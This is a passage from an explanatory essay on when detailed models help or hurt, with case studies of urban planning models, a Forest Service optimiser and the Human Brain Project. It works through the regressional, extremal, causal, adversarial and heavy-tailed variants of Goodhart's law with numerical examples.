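Some of the same researchers had already found a case in which modellers could apparently drop almost all the detail in their models. In *Irrigated areas drive irrigation water withdrawals*, Puy, Borgonovo and colleagues (2021) examined eight global models that estimate how much water each country withdraws for irrigation, and two datasets based on figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The global models use crop types, growing seasons, evaporation, weather and many other inputs. The researchers replaced all of these with a regression on the country's irrigated area alone.

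For 99 of 139 countries, the range that the researchers predicted from area alone contained at least seven of the ten existing estimates. For 26 countries, including India, Egypt and the United States, it contained all ten, and for Malta it contained none. R-squared was mostly between 0.68 and 0.95 in Africa, Asia and the Americas, but was as low as 0.5 in Europe.

Some of this agreement is expected, because the global models take irrigated area as an input from the same FAO map the researchers used. But area also accounted for roughly 70 to 90 percent of the variation in separate records from Australian irrigation systems, Colorado counties and American states, so the relationship is not just an artefact of the models.

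Reproducing the models' estimates is also easier than estimating water withdrawals correctly. A later study, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, reports estimates of the world's irrigation withdrawals ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 cubic kilometres a year. If the eight models share an error, a regression that imitates them will repeat it. The regression does show that, for national totals, the rest of each model adds little to what the irrigated area already provides. But a government can't use the regression to estimate how much water drip irrigation would save, because farmers can change their irrigation method without changing the area they irrigate.

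### The case against always simplifying

Simplicity can become a proxy too. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but this does not explain why simplicity should bear on whether a theory is true.

Some questions need detail. A climate model that averages over a mountain and the valley beside it is little use to a town deciding how high to build a flood wall. Puy and Saltelli, who criticise ever-larger models, report other scientists' arguments that finer climate models could represent the convective clouds that affect how much sunlight the Earth reflects, and that finer water models could represent local terrain, soil moisture and people's demand for water. The success of these models depends partly on data at the same scale, which Puy and colleagues say modellers often lack.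 So even if the town needs a detailed map of flood risk, the map may be too uncertain to show how high the wall should be.

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against treating parsimony, the preference for simple models, as a universal rule. It distinguishes models that are parsimonious because they have few meaningful parts from those that are parsimonious because they are inflexible and could match only a few patterns of data. Fisher's rainfall equation used 61 periods a year but was quite inflexible, since six numbers fixed the whole curve.

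A restrictive assumption helps if it is correct. Dubova and colleagues give the example of an untested drug. If most new drugs do nothing, a model that starts by assuming no effect will predict well. The same assumption would work poorly for the side effects of aspirin, which is known to act on the body in several ways. Dubova and colleagues also report little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting who will reoffend or how children in fragile families will fare, whereas extremely complex models have succeeded at predicting protein shapes.

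Their most surprising evidence comes from models with more parameters than data points, which should be useless by Fisher's reasoning. They show four curves fitted to points scattered around a cubic, a curve that takes four numbers to describe. A straight line is too rigid and predicts badly, while a cubic predicts well. A polynomial of degree 20 swings up and down between the points and predicts badly, as the usual account of overfitting suggests. But a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again as the degree increases.

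The explanation seems to be how computers choose among equally good fits. Suppose a modeller has data for one day, when two inputs both equalled 1 and the result was 10. Coefficients of 5 and 5 fit this perfectly, and so do 1,000 and −990. Gradient descent, a common fitting method, starts with both coefficients at zero and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error, which takes it to 5 and 5. If the inputs are 1 and 0.9 the next day, those coefficients predict 9.5, while 1,000 and −990 predict 109. When a model has only just enough parameters to match the data, there may be only one perfect fit, and its coefficients may well be large. With far more parameters there are many perfect fits, and gradient descent tends to find one with small coefficients.

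A huge model may therefore be less flexible in practice than its number of parameters suggests. But a close fit to past data still doesn't show that a model is good. The tame and wild coefficients fit the past equally well, and only new data can distinguish them. Nor could any number of parameters find a real relationship between the weather and Fisher's random numbers. Dubova and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well huge models perform in entirely new settings, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to predict the effects of a policy change.

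### Predicting, explaining and deciding

The modeller with 40 days of records should ignore rain when forecasting the number of patients tomorrow, but a researcher who wants to know why attendance varies should include it, because its effect is real. According to Shmueli, explanation calls for as little bias as possible, while prediction calls for the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. A false theory can still predict well enough to be useful. For example, sailors navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre of the universe.

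Researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction. Only seven of them built or tested predictive models properly.

When a model is meant to explain something, leaving out a detail can reverse the answer. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers estimated how the price of Lego sets depends on the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children came out as more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the researchers included details such as the number and weight of the pieces. Each answer may be right for a different question. A parent choosing between whole sets may want the overall difference in price, whereas someone studying the company's pricing may want to compare boxes with the same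 contents.

But detail can also hide an explanation. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell division cycle in frog embryos. The detailed model represents a network of interacting proteins and has 13 free parameters, which the modeller has to estimate from data. The reduced model replaces part of the network with a response that experimenters have measured directly, and has three free parameters. Both produce similar cycles of about 40 minutes.

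The detailed model, however, can produce the right rhythm with a much wider range of rates for making and destroying cyclin B, a key protein, because other parameters can compensate. Matching the rhythm is therefore weak evidence that any particular rate is correct. This might suit a forecaster, who doesn't need to measure parameters that barely affect the result, but a biologist who wants to know the mechanism has learned less from the good match than it might seem. The detailed model is still the one to use for studying how the molecules produce the measured response.

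Gelens and colleagues do not object to large models as such. Some simulations of the cell's skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins but follow a few rules, whose parameters experimenters can often measure separately. Whole-cell simulations, by contrast, can have far more free parameters than there are measurements to constrain them. Gelens and colleagues want modellers to compare detailed and reduced models of the same system to find out which details matter. Dubova and colleagues similarly suggest fitting a complex model first and then extracting a simpler one. Psychologists did this with about 40 million moral decisions, using a flexible machine-learning model to improve a simpler account of how people make such decisions.

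*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) supports the claim in its title for fairly simple statistical models that all share the same unbiased causal structure. Among these, the models that predicted better did not, on average, explain worse. But a researcher has to get the causal structure right before relying on this result, and that is often the hardest part of explaining anything.

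A model used to make a decision has to include whatever the decision-maker can change. An epidemic model that leaves out vaccination can't be used to compare vaccination programmes, even if it forecasts infections well. Puy and colleagues therefore prefer the model of intermediate complexity among their three Covid-19 models for judging vaccination and other interventions, and the simplest for following the likely course of infections.

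A wide range of estimates can also be enough to make a decision, provided that it covers what is really uncertain. Suppose the clinic's target is an average wait of 10 minutes. A detailed model puts the average wait with one nurse between 15 and 60 minutes, and a simple one puts it between 9 and 11. The manager can conclude from the detailed model that one nurse is not enough, but can't tell from the simple model, because its range includes waits both above and below the target.

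The nuclear waste case is harder. American regulators usually limit the dose of radiation that may reach people. Estimates become very uncertain once material enters the ground, so Puy and colleagues recommend limiting the radioactivity that leaves the buffer instead. Engineers could predict with much more confidence whether a store would meet that limit. But the limit is meant to protect people, and the radioactivity leaving the buffer is only a proxy for the harm it might do them. To set a safe limit, somebody still has to use the most uncertain part of the model to estimate how much of that material would reach drinking water.

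## Large models that outgrew their questions

The clinic's modeller wasted a few weeks of a consultant's time. Governments have paid for far larger models, some of which were of little use to their sponsors. Critics often say the modellers forgot the question, but cost, poor data or politics sometimes explains the failure better.

### American cities in the 1960s

In the 1950s the United States began building highways through and around its cities, and planners needed to know where the traffic would come from. Their watchword was "traffic is a function of land use" (Batty, 2001, *Models in planning*), so they tried to predict where people would live and work. Cities also wanted help with decaying neighbourhoods, and in 1959 Congress created a programme to support city-wide renewal plans. *The Community Renewal Program* (American Society of Planning Officials, 1962) describes it as by far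 the most significant innovation in that year's housing law.

San Francisco joined the programme and hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to build a model of its housing. *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* describes how the model simulated private market decisions and the effects of public policy, so that planners could follow changes in who lived where and in the condition of the buildings. The work needed a lot of data, and Arthur D. Little's *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) runs to 393 pages. The city spent $500,000 on the model, roughly $5 million in today's money, and then abandoned it. Douglass Lee, a planner who became the best-known critic of such models, said it cost too much to use.

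According to Batty, who has built urban models since that period, most modellers of the time assumed that a city was in or near equilibrium, adjusted their equations until the model reproduced the city as it stood, and then made a single prediction of a future equilibrium. They therefore judged progress mainly by how well the model matched the present city. Like the match with the clinic's recorded waits, this was weak evidence about what would happen if planners changed anything.

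Users got little from the effort. Batty recalls that some teams got stuck collecting data and others never finished, because computing was expensive and budgets ran out. Many of the finished models made sense only to their developers and gave results that were "often fanciful in their implications".

### Lee's seven sins

In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), Lee argued that the models had achieved almost none of their goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper way to reach it or a more useful question to ask. He also accused the models of seven sins. *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models* (Miller, 2018) responds to those charges in defense of a newer kind of model, which simulates individual people, households and firms.

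| Sin | Lee's complaint | Miller's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | Modellers try to explain too much of the city at once | Partial models miss feedback, for example between transport and housing |
| Grossness | The models work with averages too coarse to be useful | Simulating individuals gives fine detail |
| Hungriness | They need enormous amounts of data | The new models need about as much as other kinds, and far more is now available |
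| Wrongheadedness | The equations do not behave as their builders believe | Modellers can represent decisions at the level where people make them |
| Complicatedness | Even the builders cannot understand how the parts interact | Simple rules for individuals can replace complicated formulas for groups |
| Mechanicalness | Modellers bend the problem to suit the computer | As for wrongheadedness |
| Expensiveness | Data, estimation and computing cost too much | The cost is tiny beside the billions that cities spend on transport and buildings |

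Benenson (2012), in *The Revival of Urban Modeling*, lists "tuningness" in place of wrongheadedness. Tuningness means adjusting a model until its results look reasonable, so reasonable-looking results cannot then serve as a test of the model.

Miller's reply on grossness is good. Suppose half the households in a district earn $20,000 and half earn $100,000, and a household buys a second car once it earns $70,000. The average household earns $60,000, so a model of average households predicts no second cars, although half the households have one. A model that lists the households separately predicts the correct number with one simple rule. It has more parts but is easier to understand, which also supports Miller's reply on complicatedness.

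The reply on expensiveness is weaker. A model that costs a thousandth as much as a railway is worth its cost only if it improves the decision about the railway, and Miller grants that the real test is whether models are cost-effective. Miller also belongs to a Toronto team that builds these models, but is frank about their faults. Modellers are tempted to divide the city ever more finely, until the extra detail adds more noise than information. They also seldom run a model often enough to know how much its results vary by chance. If repeated runs under the same policy differ by 300 households in some district, a difference of 200 between one run with a new station and one without is almost no evidence of the station's effect. At least one team did better in the 1960s. Benenson notes that modellers of Greensboro, North Carolina, started their simulation from 1948 and compared the median run,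 not the best-fitting one, with the real city of 1960.

Lee returned to the subject in a 1994 special issue of a planning journal, which also carried a reply from Britton Harris, a pioneer of urban modelling who thought Lee had missed the real problems. Batty, another contributor, reports that all of them agreed to some extent that practical troubles had largely kept the models out of policy-making, but that the deeper difficulties were poor theory and doubtful relevance to policy. The defenders had accepted a good part of Lee's case but still disputed whether the field was dead. *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, a 2014 commentary, was still asking whether modellers were beyond the seven sins.

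Figures on the use of urban models suggest a partial recovery. Miller's *Integrated urban modeling* (2018) cites a 2013 review which found that modellers had developed about 200 systems over 40 years and that between 20 and 40 were in active use. Miller calls this "hardly a major success story" and says that the field is stagnating. Some regions had adopted models, but others had abandoned theirs. UrbanSim's *How Useful are Urban Models in 2022?* (2022) reports that 14 of roughly 400 American metropolitan planning organisations were using the company's models, along with several federal agencies and national laboratories. That count comes from the vendor and doesn't show whether the models improved any decisions.

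### Did the urban modellers lose their purpose?

San Francisco's model is a poor example of a lost purpose, though it's the most famous of these failures. It was built specifically to test renewal policies. Its builders modeled housing meticulously but left out transport entirely, perhaps because the city is so small. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) argues that urban models are useful when they are limited to one sector, as San Francisco's was. The city abandoned the model because of its running costs, which somebody could have estimated before spending the $500,000.

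Even so, cost may not be the full explanation, since cities do find money for things they need. Garry Brewer wrote a book about the San Francisco model and a similar model for Pittsburgh. DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, found the book's criticisms incisive and recommended it to the politicians, bureaucrats and consultants of its title. Batty cites Brewer for the view that the biggest problem with the models of that period was that they did not suit what policy-makers wanted. Janet Pack, who surveyed planning organisations in the 1970s, similarly found that planners mostly wanted simple models for forecasting and made less use of comprehensive ones for evaluating policies.

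Elsewhere Batty puts more weight on ignorance, saying nobody understood cities well enough to model them. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. If the problem was ignorance, even a modeller with a clear question would have given a bad answer.

The planners' questions also changed. Modellers had designed their equations around distance and movement because they were predicting traffic. By the 1970s planners were also worried about segregation, fairness and the housing market, which are not so simply related to distance. Modellers responded by adding sectors to much the same structure. This is some evidence of drift, because they kept a structure designed for traffic long after traffic forecasts had stopped being the main thing anyone wanted. But it is a little unfair to blame the modellers for forgetting a purpose that their clients had moved away from.

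### The Forest Service's best year

In the late 1970s the US Forest Service built a linear programming model to work out how best to use the government's land. Cutting more trees on a hillside, for example, supplies more timber but makes the hillside less attractive to hikers. Sterman describes the model in the 1985 guide to computer models. In linear programming, the modeller lists the available choices, such as how many hectares to log in each valley, picks a quantity to maximise, and writes down the limits that the choices must respect. The computer then finds the best combination.

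The Forest Service's model had thousands of choices and tens of thousands of constraints. Each run took hours or even days on a large computer, and the staff spent months looking for typing errors in the model's database. But the model only calculated the best use of the forests for a single year. It left out how logging an area would affect its later ecology, how long new trees would take to grow, and how timber prices and the demand for land might change.

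Suppose that felling a hectare earns $10,000, that leaving it standing is worth $500 a year to visitors, and that visitors will stay away for the 60 years that new trees need to mature. A model that covers only one year compares $10,000 with $500, so its best plan is to fell every tree the limits allow. Over 60 years, however, the lost visits add up to $30,000. Even if the service discounts future benefits at 3 percent a year, they are worth about $13,800 today, and it should leave the trees alone. Adding more valleys and limits to the model would not correct the mistake of counting only one year of lost visits.

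The technique has two further weaknesses that a larger model does not fix. It assigns no value to anything the modeller leaves out of the quantity to be maximised, so such things are protected only if one of the limits covers them. It also requires all relationships to be linear. Sterman gives the example of a warehouse where a 10 percent stock shortage cuts deliveries by 2 percent. A linear model would predict that the warehouse, when empty, still delivers 80 percent of its normal shipments.

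Sterman tells this story to warn readers about optimisation, and he builds simulation models, the main alternative. He does not name the model or say what the service did with the results, so readers cannot tell whether a bad plan followed. He also covers only some of the agency's modelling. From about 1980 the Forest Service made national forests use another linear programming model, FORPLAN, which scheduled logging over many decades. The complaint about planning for a single year therefore did not apply to FORPLAN, though its users still had to cope with a very large model. A one-year plan like the earlier model's can work for campsites if the service revises it every year, but not for logging, because planners cannot replace a felled forest the following year.

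The staff probably remembered that they were planning forests, but took a question about decades to a method that could handle thousands of details only by ignoring time. Lee would have called this mechanicalness. If that is what happened, the purpose was lost when somebody chose the method, and the months of debugging that followed went into perfecting an answer to a different question.

### Models that nobody used

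Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, studied models of national development with Jennifer Robinson. *Insuring the Usefulness of Models in Forecasting Human Needs* (Meadows and Robinson, 1981) observes that people had built many models of problems such as hunger and energy supply but had used very few of them. It says the most important single cause is "probably" the tendency to model a whole system instead of a specific problem. This agrees with Sterman's rule, but Meadows and Sterman both came out of Forrester's school of system dynamics, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Meadows and Robinson also blame some of the excess detail on clients, because those who know a system intimately often ask for all of it, and modellers who are good at detail are happy to include it.

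Meadows and Robinson considered six explanations for why policy-makers ignore models, all of which they deliberately exaggerated:

- Policy-makers are boors who hear only what they want to hear.
- Modellers are clowns who hide behind jargon and never finish on time.
- Good modelling takes a rare combination of technical and social talent.
- Modellers and clients live in different worlds and misunderstand each other.
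- The field is young, and everyone is still learning.
- There is no problem, because both sides are already getting what they want.

They judged all six to be partly true but set aside the first three as unhelpful, since an agency that believes them has no way to improve. That is sensible for people who have to work together, but it doesn't show that the first three explain fewer failures.

They illustrate the first two with an imaginary project. A client already favours policy X and wants a model to help sell the policy to a rival agency. The modeller needs a contract to keep the staff together, and asks for 20 years of labour and 6,000 hours of computing. The work arrives late, in language the client cannot follow, and the client ignores its finding that policy X does more harm than good.

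Most people would call this model a failure, but it showed whether policy X was any good, which was the question it was meant to address. Whether anyone uses a model is therefore a poor test of whether its builders kept to their purpose. Similarly, of the 160 or more urban models in Miller's count that were no longer in use in 2013, some may have produced sound answers that nobody wanted, and others may have already served their purpose.

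The "no problem" explanation is the most uncomfortable of the six. Modellers get to play with mathematics and win tenure, while clients look scientific and put off a decision by saying they are studying the issue. If both sides wanted this, the project has not lost its purpose. But taxpayers who were told that the model would help end hunger can complain that they were never told its real purpose.

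### Simulating a brain

The Blue Brain Project in neuroscience is a harder case, because its builders openly wanted a realistic model. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the project in 2005 with the help of an IBM supercomputer. His team planned to reconstruct a small piece of a rat's brain, neuron by neuron, and then work up to larger brains. In 2009 Markram said publicly that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years.

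In 2013, the European Commission chose a much bigger successor, the Human Brain Project, for one of its flagship research grants. The planned budget was about €1 billion over ten years. The organisers promised a simulation of the human brain, a better understanding of brain diseases, and new kinds of computer modelled on the brain.

The quarrel became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders removed most research on cognition from its core. More than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and several hundred others soon added their names. They called the project too narrow and badly governed, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott. Peter Dayan, then head of a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, called the goal of a large-scale simulation "radically premature".

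The scientific objection resembles Sterman's warning about modelling systems. No simulation can include every molecule in a neuron. Modellers can decide which ones to leave out if they are trying to explain something specific, such as how people recognise faces, but not if their only goal is to reproduce the brain faithfully.

Markram and other defenders replied that neuroscientists publish thousands of papers a year that nobody fits together, and that trying to build a brain would force them to combine these results and would expose the gaps. They also thought of the simulation as an instrument, which, like a telescope, could be built without a particular question in mind. They argued that a good enough simulation would let other researchers run experiments that they could never run on an animal.

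This is a respectable argument, and it fits Parker's view that accurate representation can be a purpose in its own right. But the comparison with a telescope has a weakness, because astronomers can check a telescope by pointing it at something they already know, and what they see next comes from the sky, whereas a simulation's results come from its builders' data and assumptions. Researchers can trust a simulation on a new question only if someone has shown that it is accurate in the respects that question depends on, so they still need to specify a question.

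Blue Brain published its simulation of a piece of rat brain in 2015. It contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million connections, in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Experimenters had measured only a small share of the possible types of connection in the rat tissue, so the team inferred the rest from rules about how neurons of different shapes meet. The simulation produced some findings. For example, the neurons switched abruptly between firing together and firing independently as the team varied the level of calcium around them. Critics thought this was too little for ten years of work.

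By then the Human Brain Project had changed direction. In March 2015 a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre, largely sided with the critics. It recommended bringing cognitive research back and criticised the project for raising unrealistic expectations. The project's three-man governing board, which included Markram, had already agreed to give up its powers. The project then put more effort into shared atlases, data and computing. It finished in September 2023, having spent about €600 million without producing a simulation of the human brain. Its organisers counted more than 3,000 publications and 160 digital tools.

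One of the project's most practical results came from a far less detailed model. Some people with epilepsy need surgery, and the surgeon has to find the tissue where their seizures begin. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille represents each region of a patient's brain with a few equations instead of millions of neurons, and connects the regions using scans of that patient. The group then uses the model to estimate where the seizures start. French hospitals enrolled about 350 patients in a trial to test whether this improves the results of surgery. The trial can fail if patients don't have fewer seizures, whereas a project to make a brain model more realistic has no such test.

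Blue Brain kept remarkably close to its announced purpose, and whether that purpose was a good one is a separate question. The Human Brain Project is a more mixed case. Its sponsors wanted treatments and computers as well as a simulation, and its early leaders treated the simulation as the way to get them, although nobody had shown that either required so much biological detail. When the leaders cut the cognitive research, they removed many of the people who could have suggested questions for the simulation to answer. The simulation seems to have crowded out the goals it was meant to serve. But politics also played a large part in the crisis, because hundreds of laboratories under a single grant were competing for control of European neuroscience, and a project of that size would have made enemies even if it had been well aimed.

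Both projects left working tools. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and in 2025 a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, began offering Blue Brain's models and software to outside researchers. EBRAINS, the European platform that grew out of the Human Brain Project, received a further €38 million from the Commission for 2024 to 2026. Researchers now use these tools to study their own questions, as Markram said they would, and can ignore any detail they don't need.

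## Why optimising a proxy can part it from the goal

The leaders of the Human Brain Project seem to have let a simulation crowd out the treatments and computers it was meant to deliver. But people can also miss a goal they still remember, because they choose or act by a proxy for it. Economists noticed this when central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply.

### A remark about money

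In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, hoping to keep inflation down. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

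At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a joke and based it on a few observations. At about the same time, the economist Robert Lucas argued more rigorously that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship measured under the old policy may fail under the new one. Goodhart thinks his remark covers Lucas's point and also the incentives of officials, who want to show that they met the targets they set and so may ignore signs of manipulation.

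Some of the breakdown needs neither explanation. The oil shock of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. A bank that picks the steadiest of several relationships will also tend to pick one that has been steady partly by chance, as Napier Shaw probably did with autumn rainfall.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes, perhaps earlier. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but they lost their value and harmed the teaching once scores became the goal.

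The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, after Keith Hoskin had proposed a similar version. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

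Campbell's law is the most pessimistic of these statements because it describes the thing being monitored getting worse. Strathern's describes only the measure becoming less informative, which can happen while pursuing the measure still does some good.

### The best of a thousand rotas

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted these failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional failure requires nothing but an imperfect measurement. If G is the goal and M the proxy, then

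M = G + noise

and anyone who chooses the option with the highest M is choosing partly for noise.

Suppose the clinic's manager has 1,000 possible staff rotas and a model that scores each one. Each score is the rota's true value plus noise. The true values and the noise are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 such numbers is about 3.24 on average, so the best rota is worth about that much. Adding the noise raises the standard deviation of the scores to √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score is about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. The true values and the noise vary equally, so each supplies half of that score on average, and a manager who picks the top-scoring rota expects a value of 4.6 but gets about 2.3.

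This is disappointing, but still much better than the average of 0 from picking a rota at random. The manager should expect half the benefit the model predicts and still choose the same rota.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for a proxy with independent noise: the genuine share of the gain equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. Here the correlation is 0.71, so the share is one half. It stays the same however many options the manager compares, so a longer search keeps helping. With a million rotas, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. The winner's worth and the gap between its score and its worth would both have grown from 2.3 to 3.4.

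Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because any inexact proxy contains some error. It arises whenever modellers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes researchers who try many settings for a model and report only the top score. If the clinic's modeller tried 100 equally good versions, and chance varied their measured accuracy with a standard deviation of one minute, the version with the best score would look about 2.5 minutes more accurate than it was. The whole gain would be noise, which is the kind of overfitting that Fisher corrected for in the wheat data.

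### Past the range anyone has seen

In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal well over the range that people have observed, and somebody then pushes it far outside that range. Let x be the amount of detail in a model, and let the model's usefulness be

usefulness = x − x²/20

The first unit of detail adds 0.95 to the model's usefulness. Each further unit adds less, perhaps because the modeller has to estimate more from the same records and the manager finds the results harder to follow. Usefulness peaks at 5 when x is 10. It falls back to zero when x is 20, where the model is no better for the client than having none, and to −15 when x is 30.

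Somebody who had seen only models with between 0 and 3 units of detail could not guess this. If those models were spread evenly, the correlation between detail and usefulness would be 0.999. Over the range from 0 to 20 it is exactly zero, because the fall after 10 mirrors the rise before it. Better measurement would help the manager with the rotas but not here, because x contains no noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two groups. In some, the relationship is the same everywhere but people have fitted too simple a curve to it, such as a straight line through the first three units of detail. In others, the relationship changes at some point. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmosphere's boundary layer, so a formula that is correct for the lower air gives wrong results higher up.

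El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated optimising a model with one wrong number in it. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The model used to choose the algorithm set the strength of the user's original taste at ten times its true value, and so underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the model's scores correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest score gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539.

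El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as strong evidence that the same thing happens in practice, and the numbers depend heavily on their formula for satisfaction. The formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect recommendation but only about 100 for one that misses by a tenth of a unit, so a small error in the model can remove nearly all of the score. A formula that penalised small misses less would probably have shown a smaller loss.

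### Acting on the proxy, and other people's choices

The manager with 1,000 rotas only selects among options that already exist. Causal failure arises when somebody's intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be perfectly accurate, but a large number of windmills will slow the wind.

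A proxy and a goal can also move together because they share a cause. Clean records, for example, make a clinic model fit the past better and also make its advice better. If X is the quality of the records, then

fit = X + e₁
quality of advice = X + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects each of them. If X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and vary equally, fit and advice have a correlation of 0.5. A modeller who cleans the records improves both. Once every modeller has done so, X no longer varies and the correlation drops to zero. Fit has ceased to be a good measure in Strathern's sense, although everybody's advice has improved.

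A modeller can also adjust the nurse's working speed by hand until the simulated waits match the recorded ones. That raises e₁ but leaves the advice unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and Benenson lists it as "tuningness" among the sins of urban modellers. We can't tell from the records of past projects how a modeller will raise the fit next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that the choice that maximises the proxy will also maximise the goal. It also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful.

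Adversarial failure involves another person with a different goal. The familiar cause is a reward. In a story that may be a legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. But Manheim and Garrabrant show that adversarial failure can happen without any reward, if the other person knows which proxy will be used to make the decision and can choose first.

Suppose a consultant builds models for a client and also wants to sell the client software. Half of the models need the software. Independently of that, chance makes half of the models fit the client's records better than their quality warrants, and the other half worse. The consultant submits only the models that need the software and fit better by chance, and those that don't need it and fit worse by chance. The client, unaware of this selection, picks the model with the best fit, which will usually be one that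 needs the software. Fit was unrelated to needing the software among all the models the consultant built, but the consultant created a connection by choosing which ones to show.

### Why harm is hard to construct

Scott Garrabrant asked for a simple mathematical example in which optimising something close to the goal gives a worse result than not optimising at all. John Wentworth observed in *Constructing Goodhart* that such an example is surprisingly hard to find. A proxy with ordinary noise doesn't produce this result, as the rotas show, because the highest-scoring option is usually good as well as lucky.

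Wentworth's answer uses the old story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Buying another machine affects only the number, so a manager can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so the same proxy can mislead a manager who is choosing a mould. The number would be a safe proxy for every decision only if it were a bottleneck, meaning that the factory could affect the value of the nails only by changing their number.

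Even then, harm is not certain. Say the factory gets 100 kilograms of steel a day, and builders pay one cent for any nail that weighs at least 4 grams and nothing for a lighter one. If the factory starts with 10-gram nails, it makes 10,000 a day, worth $100. To make more, it uses smaller moulds. At 4 grams it makes 25,000 nails, worth $250, but at 2 grams it makes 50,000 worthless ones. Pushing for more nails therefore raises the factory's income until they weigh 4 grams, and a factory that started at that weight would lose all its income by doing so.

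The starting point also determined the outcome in Neth's arithmetic, and Wentworth gives a reason to expect a bad starting point. People usually agree at once to a change that improves one thing and harms nothing else, so most working systems have no such changes left to make. Economists call such a system Pareto-optimal. Raising the proxy further must then harm something else that people value, though the gain may outweigh the harm until the system passes its best point.

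This reasoning can explain why a proxy often works well at first. Early on, the clinic's modeller can improve the fit by correcting a wrong arrival rate, which takes almost no time and doesn't make the model harder to understand. Later improvements require adding detail, which takes time and does make the model harder to understand.

Wentworth gives no evidence that real systems have run out of free improvements, and the Lego experiment suggests that people often miss such improvements. If organisations miss them too, optimising a crude proxy could help for longer than Wentworth expects.

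### Rare and enormous errors

Even independent noise can lead to a bad choice if a few of the errors are very large. Suppose the manager's scores are now exact, except that one entry in every 1,000 has a typing error that adds a random amount, usually many thousands of points. The more rotas the manager compares, the more likely the winner is to have come first because of a typing error.

| Rotas compared | Average true value of the winner, with the normal noise used earlier | Average true value of the winner, with rare slips |
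|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The scores with slips are the better guide when the manager is choosing among 10 or 100 rotas. With 10,000, the top score is almost certain to be a typing error, so the manager might as well have picked a rota at random.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An error with an upper limit does not strictly qualify, but it has the same effect here because the limit is far above any true score. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained how heavy-tailed errors differ from normally distributed ones. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Each further step is so unlikely that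 a very high score usually combines a fairly good option with a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a single huge error than from such a combination.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as selection gets stricter, the goal eventually falls back to its ordinary average if three conditions hold. The error must be independent of the goal, it must meet a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and its tail must be sufficiently heavier than the goal's. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the goal without limit.

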